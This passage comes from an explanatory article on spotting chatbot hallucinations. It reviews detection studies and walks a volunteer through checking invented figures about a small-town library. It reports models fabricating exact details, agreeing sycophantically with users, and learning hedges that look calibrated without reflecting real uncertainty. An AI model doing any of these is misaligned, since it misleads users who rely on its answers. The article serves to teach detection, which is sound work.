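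Entropy did not work for citations. It flagged real ones more strongly than invented ones, probably because a real reference requires specific details that the model may be less sure of. Adding a search for the cited works raised the number of errors found to about 128.

According to the paper's appendix, the AUC figures for length and entropy compare responses to knowable and unknowable questions, not right and wrong answers. The models made only 194 errors in total, so they must have responded acceptably to at least half of the 400 unknowable questions, mostly by declining to answer. Length and entropy may therefore partly reflect the kind of question rather than whether the answer is false. Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect responses within each category, which may have made length look less useful than it is. They are also inconsistent about whether fabrications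 have higher or lower entropy.

Their paper also includes a proof that nobody can reliably detect fabrication from text alone. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. A model might report the conclusion correctly if the study exists, or invent the same sentence if it doesn't, and a reader who can't check will see no difference. The proof assumes, plausibly, that such fabrications exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are, and therefore how many false answers a cue might catch.

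Even some methods that use more than an answer's text barely detect certain errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Scientist QA, a set of questions that models can get wrong even when they can answer the relevant facts separately. Three measures of the model's uncertainty had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.58. Semantic entropy scored 0.53, compared with an average of 0.79 in the tests that Yona's team reviewed. The errors were much easier to detect with the right evidence: a checking program with access to full profiles of the scientists scored 0.81 in one version and 0.99 in another.

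### Whether detail itself predicts error

Neither of these studies isolates specificity, the central feature of false precision. The closest evidence is Ellinger and Groh's finding that 59% of Ministral's wrong dates had the right year, so many of the errors were only in the day or month. But that finding compares two versions of the same answer, so it can't show whether a model's exact answers are false more often than its vague ones.

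Detailed answers could be wrong more or less often than coarse ones. An exact date can't be right more often than the year it contains, but a model may give more detail on subjects it knows better, which could make its detailed answers more accurate on average. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to let a model choose how precisely to answer questions about equally obscure subjects, then compare the error rates of its exact and coarse answers. Until someone measures this, the main reason to treat fine detail as a cue to a false answer is how models produce it.

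### How well people spot errors unaided

Many users believe they can recognise a hallucination. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered one, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Another 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had encountered any.

As that participant recognized, the problem with such surveys is that people can describe only the hallucinations they noticed. Those are likely to be the clumsy ones, because people who believe a well-written false date don't remember it as an error.

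People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could usually tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. They also said its errors often involved highly specific or technical topics. This fits the idea that errors are more common on such topics, but people may also notice more errors on topics they know in detail.

Experimental results are less encouraging. In Palod and colleagues' study of difficult science problems, people who saw only the answers rejected 46% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. If 20% of answers were false, an answer these readers rejected would have about a 22% chance of being false, so their judgment is nearly worthless as a test. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study did little better, with AUCs of about 0.6.

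*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that its participants could not detect hallucinated content in explanations of a computer agent's behaviour. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds that a participant perceived a hallucination were 1.62 times as high when the explanation contained one, but given the reported standard error, the plausible range for that ratio is roughly 0.3 to 10, which includes both very good detection and detection worse than chance.

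None of these experiments tested people on obscure dates and figures, which readers would probably find even harder to judge than science problems.

### Cases in which the cues mislead

Exact true facts, such as famous people's birth dates and physical constants, cause most of the false alarms. Surprising facts also cause false alarms for readers who rely on plausibility. Such a reader would reject the true claim that a day on Venus is longer than a Venusian year.

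The cues miss errors that are vague or hedged. If the Ostrey Mills library opened in 1927, "the 1940s" is wrong but not overly precise, and "probably 1931" is as wrong as "1931". Mason and Anand likewise counted an answer as incorrect if it began by admitting uncertainty and then made something up. A reader who ignored the hedge would come away with a false belief.

A common misconception can show none of the three cues. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The figure is round, the question of how much of the brain people use has an answer, and a reader can easily find a source because many books and websites make the claim. The model may also repeat the claim every time it gets the question. Researchers check for such errors separately, with test sets such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions.

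An exact figure about an obscure library can also cause a false alarm when the chatbot has retrieved it from the library's annual report. Yona and colleagues add that good search results can hide a model's poor awareness of its own limits. This weakness may reappear when a search fails or returns conflicting pages, and the resulting answer may look just like one based on a good source.

### Training that changes the style of an answer

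Developers can also change how often a cue appears without changing how often the model is wrong. In the example with a 20% base rate, 160 of 200 false claims and 320 of 800 true ones contain confident, exact detail. Suppose the developer then trains the model to sound modest, and it adds "I believe" or rounds the number in 90% of those claims, chosen regardless of whether they are true, and the rounding doesn't make any false claims true.

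Only 16 false claims and 32 true ones would still carry the cue. A flagged claim would be false 33% of the time, as before. But the chance that an unflagged claim is false would rise from about 8% to 19%, because 184 of the 200 false claims would lack the cue. If the training softened false claims more often than true ones, the chance that a flagged claim is false would fall below 33%.

Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to sound uncertain without its hedges reflecting its actual uncertainty. For example, it might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Its answers would look well judged on average, since models make more errors about rare names, but the hedges wouldn't distinguish a rare fact the model had learned from one it was inventing.

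Fixed training examples can cause the same problem. An example is misleading if it teaches the model to reply "I don't know" when it does know the answer, or to answer confidently when it doesn't. What the model knows also changes during training, so examples that were right at the start can become wrong.

If training instead ties exactness to the model's confidence, exactness can become a modest reason to believe an answer. After Ellinger and Groh's fine-tuning, all four models were more likely to give coarser answers than before on questions where their original confidence had been low. An exact date from a model trained this way is therefore more likely to reflect high confidence. A reader usually can't tell from one answer which kind of training produced it.

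Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than wording, because under standard training a model can't change its entropy independently of its answers. They leave open whether a developer could deliberately train a model to do so. Training a model to admit ignorance can also make entropy less useful, since a trained "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a well-known fact. Users of many leading models can't see token probabilities, so for most readers wording is the only one of these signals available.

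## Checks a user can make on a suspicious answer

Suppose a volunteer in Ostrey Mills who is writing the text for a plaque asks a chatbot about the public library. It answers that the library opened on 12 May 1927 with 3,412 books and cost $18,650 to build. Such exact details about an obscure building make her suspicious. She can question the chatbot further, which takes minutes, or look for a source, which may take an afternoon. All the chatbot's replies in this example are invented.

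### Asking again

The volunteer asks the same question in a new conversation each time until she has five answers. She shouldn't ask again in the old conversation, because the model predicts its next words from everything already there and could copy its first answer. For the same reason, she should leave the date out of her question and turn off any feature that carries information between conversations.

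| Conversation | Opening date | Books | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May 1927 | 3,412 | $18,650 |
| 2 | 4 October 1926 | 2,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | 12 May 1927 | 850 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 1928 | 5,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | June 1924 | 1,200 | $12,000 |

She then keeps the most specific detail that all five answers share. All the dates fall in the 1920s, so she keeps only the decade. The answers share nothing useful about the books or the cost, so she drops both figures. This applies DRAG by hand, with a slightly stricter standard than the 16 in 20 that Ellinger and Groh required.

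Two matching answers are only weak evidence that the model usually gives that answer. If it gives 12 May 1927 half the time, a second answer has a 50% chance of repeating that date, while four further answers have only about a 6% chance of all repeating it. If it gives the date 90% of the time, the chance of four repeats is about 66%. Five matching answers therefore suggest that the model gives that date most of the time, but the date may still be wrong. The answers will also match if the software always picks the most likely token, or if the chatbot finds the same web page each time.

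Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this comparison into an automatic test. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% contained something false. For each passage, GPT-3 also wrote 20 more versions with more randomness. In one form of the test, a language model checks whether each new version supports a given sentence, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's score is the average. A sentence giving the date 12 May 1927 would score 0.9 if only 2 of the 20 versions supported it.

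The test detected false sentences better than methods based on the model's word probabilities. However, about a third of the sentences were only partly false, and a single score for a sentence can't show which detail is wrong. It would be better for the volunteer to compare the date, the number of books and the cost separately.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Their method puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. In the simpler of its two versions, it then calculates

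semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. If two of the ten name 12 May and the other eight each name a different date, the result is 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten answers.

The result depends on how finely the method separates meanings. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a hallucination. A person comparing answers by hand can avoid this mistake by counting a full date and the matching year as agreement on the year.

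For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The volunteer can likewise ask about the library's first stock of books in a separate conversation.

A user can also reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts a company's profit at $3.7 billion when asked about "Q2 2024" and at $4.1 billion when asked about "the second quarter of 2024". At least one of those figures must be wrong.

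### Errors that repeat

Asking again works best on errors that vary from one answer to the next. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these "transient" hallucinations and contrasts them with "stubborn" ones, in which the model keeps giving the same false answer. Stubborn errors can come from the training text. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) lists misconceptions, myths and partial knowledge among their causes, and notes that rewording the question is unlikely to change these answers.

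Small models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each trivia question three times. When all three answers were wrong, at least two of them agreed in 59% to 77% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball.

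Agreement barely separated these repeated errors from correct answers (AUC 0.34 to 0.55), but it worked much better for errors that varied (0.80 to 0.96). Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement to sort the errors. When they instead measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, repeated errors were still harder to detect, but the gap was smaller.

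The study probably overstates how often errors repeat, because it left out questions that a model answered correctly at least once in three attempts, and many of those must have produced inconsistent answers. Even so, a user is likely to learn more from disagreement than from agreement. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are false, and that asking again confirms 60% of the false answers and 90% of the true ones. Of the 84 confirmed answers, 12 (14%) are false, only a little better than the original 20%. Half of the 16 unconfirmed answers are false.

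A model can also be very certain of a false answer even though it gives the right one when asked differently. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after various introductions. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when an introduction told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

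With the most natural introductions, the models got about 4% to 11% of these questions wrong. Between 9% and 43% of those errors were highly certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. For the chat models, the range was 15% to 31% with semantic entropy, the measure closest to what the volunteer is doing. These percentages cover only errors about facts the model could recall, so they don't show what share of all hallucinations are certain.

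Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, because the model answers at least one version correctly. But errors made with high certainty recurred across different introductions to the question more often than other errors did.

Some of the same researchers had reported similar results earlier that year in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025). They found that 10% to 40% of such errors were highly certain. Their prompts included a child's request for help with a school project. In one comparison, about a fifth of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 on the first token of the answer in the ordinary version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the chat version. The problem also appeared in a larger model, Gemma 2 27B.

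A second chatbot may catch an error that the first one repeats. In the HACK experiments, any two models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on facts that both could recall. However, agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because their training data may contain the same myth or their answers may draw on the same web page.

Asking again probably works better on some subjects than others. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish errors that come from a learned association from those that don't. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Inside the model, this kind of error looks much like the recall of a true fact. Existing detection methods had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on such errors in a Llama model, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the other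 errors.

Only about 1% of the model's errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers came from a strong association, compared with about 29% on the most popular subjects. If the same is true of other models, asking again should work better for a question about the Ostrey Mills library than for one about a famous library.

### Asking how sure the model is

Replying "Are you sure?", as many users would, is easy, but the model's response is weak evidence that the original answer is right or wrong, partly because the model is judging its own words.

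In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured this effect in six openly available models. They took multiple-choice questions with four options and asked for the model's confidence in each option separately. They placed the option in the conversation as if the model had given it in one version, and as if the user had in the other. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a phrase such as "somewhat high", and as the probability the model gave the word "true".

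Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the user supplied the options, it ranged from about 135% to 243%. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence in it by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.2, the increases were 8 to 22 points.

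The researchers chose which option to present as the model's own, so the extra confidence can't have come from the model's reasons for picking it. The volunteer should therefore expect a "yes" to "Are you sure?" even if the date is false. If the model takes the date back, she still doesn't know that it was wrong, because models also tend to agree with users (called sycophancy) and may treat the question as a hint.

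Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's. The volunteer could start a new conversation and write, "I have read that the Ostrey Mills library opened on 12 May 1927. How likely is that to be correct, from 0% to 100%?" She could then ask the same question about 4 October 1926 and 9 June 1924 in separate conversations. If the model gives the three dates 70%, 60% and 55%, the total is 185%. At least one of those percentages must be far too high, and she has no good reason to trust the 70%.

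A low percentage is a reason to drop the date, but a high one doesn't confirm it, because the totals were well above 100% even when the user supplied the answers. Asking the question again is probably a better use of her time. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

### Asking for less detail

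The volunteer can also tell the chatbot that it doesn't have to be exact. In a new conversation, she might write, "When did the Ostrey Mills library open? If you aren't sure of the day, give the year or the decade. If you aren't sure of that, say you don't know."

In *Reduce hallucinations*, its guide for people who build software with Claude, Anthropic claims that giving a model permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. Ellinger and Groh measured much smaller effects on dates. They tested two instructions, one to reply "IDK" when uncertain and the other to give the most precise reliable answer, with a less precise answer or an abstention if necessary.

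| Model | No instruction | "IDK" when uncertain | Finest reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 13.8% (−0.74) | 14.8% (−0.71) | 13.8% (−0.74) |
| Ministral 3 | 38.4% (−0.24) | 39.6% (−0.20) | 39.3% (−0.20) |
| Qwen3.5 | 61.0% (0.20) | 60.1% (0.20) | 62.3% (0.22) |
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% (−0.03) | 53.5% (0.12) | 56.9% (0.07) |

*Accuracy on questions about dates, with average utility in brackets.*

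Only Gemma, the largest of the four models, improved much when asked for the most specific answer it could give reliably. On questions about places, the same request cut Ministral's accuracy from 44.1% to 36.6%. Results were better when Yona's team allowed PaLM 2-M to say "I don't know".

If the chatbot now answers "the 1920s", that fits what the volunteer found by asking again. If it repeats 12 May 1927, she has learned little, because models often fail to follow such instructions.

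For the number of books and the cost, she can ask the model for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. If the range is 500 to 6,000 books, she shouldn't put 3,412 on a plaque. A narrow range would be less informative, because models often give ranges that are too narrow. If the range excludes the original figure, she should trust neither answer.

### Asking about something invented

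Another check tests the model's tendency to invent details rather than the answer itself. A user can make up a town, such as "Tolver Ferry", and search the web to make sure no such place exists. In a new conversation, the user then asks the model when the town's public library opened, how many books it had and what it cost to build.

The user should keep the original wording rather than ask whether the town exists, because Jung and Gonen got sharply different results from those two kinds of question.

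If the chatbot also gives an opening day, a number of books and a cost for the fictional library in Tolver Ferry, it can produce such details without any record behind them. The exactness of the Ostrey Mills answer is then no evidence that a record exists. That answer could still be true, because a model that invents details about fictional libraries may have learned real ones about Ostrey Mills.

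One refusal shows little about the model's habits. A model that invents an answer for one in three fictional towns will decline a question about one town 67% of the time, but it will decline questions about all of five different towns only about 13% of the time. Asking about three to five fictional names is therefore a better test than asking about one.

A model that always declines questions about invented places may still be wrong about a real place whose name it recognises. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions that it had been getting wrong. It learned to decline 82% of the questions where its errors weren't based on strong associations, but only 33% of those where they were. Invented names probably resemble the easier group, because the model has no associations with them. The check is also of little use for a chatbot that searches the web, which may decline only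 because its search for Tolver Ferry finds nothing.

### Opening the source

None of these checks can confirm the opening date, because the chatbot supplies all the evidence. To confirm it, the volunteer needs a source she can read herself. If the chatbot names the library's annual report for 1928, she should check that the report exists, that it contains the figures, and that they describe what the chatbot claims.

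She can look for the report in a library catalogue or ask the county archive. A failed web search doesn't prove that the chatbot invented it, since many small-town records are not online. If the archive holds a full run of the annual reports and has none for 1928, that is much stronger evidence that the reference is false.

Once she has the report, she should look for "3,412" and read the text around it. The number might be how many books the library lent in its first year, not how many it opened with. The $18,650 might be a grant that paid for only part of the building, and 12 May 1927 might be the day the council voted to build it.

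A chatbot can speed up the search if she gives it the document. Anthropic's guide recommends having the model find a direct quotation for each claim and remove any claim it can't support this way. For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, the guide suggests extracting the relevant quotations first. The volunteer should then find each quotation in the report herself, because a model can misquote a document or quote it out of context.

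If the chatbot names no source, she can search for the library's history rather than for "12 May 1927", which would be more likely to turn up pages that repeat the date. A recent web page that gives the date without a reference is weak support, because its author may have copied it, perhaps from a chatbot. A newspaper report from that week in 1927 would be much better evidence, though newspapers make mistakes too.

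### Which checks to make

The table puts the checks in order of cost. The times are rough estimates for one person and one answer.

| Check | Time | Result that should lower trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for less detail | 1 minute | A coarser answer or "I don't know" | Casual curiosity |
| Ask how sure the model is, in a fresh conversation | 1–3 minutes | A low percentage, or totals above 100% | Never on its own |
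| Ask again four times | 5 minutes | Answers that differ | Deciding which details to drop |
| Ask about invented subjects | 5–10 minutes | Exact details about things that don't exist | Deciding how far to trust a chatbot on a type of question |
| Open the source | Minutes to days | No source, no such figure, or a figure for something else | Anything that someone will publish, pay for or act on |

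Passing several of the quick checks gives less assurance than it seems to, because they all rely on the same model. If its training text contained a false opening date, the model may repeat that date five times, report 95% confidence in it and decline to discuss Tolver Ferry.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more thoroughly a user should check the answer. If a date meant for a plaque has a 40% chance of being wrong and a new plaque costs $500, using the date unchecked carries an expected loss of $200, which easily justifies a trip to the archive. For a pub quiz, asking the model again is enough. For a drug dose or a court filing, a user should go straight to the source, since no result from the quicker checks would make that step unnecessary.

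If the volunteer finds only the county history, which dates the library to the 1920s, the plaque can still say "Opened in the 1920s". It should leave out the day, the number of books and the cost.
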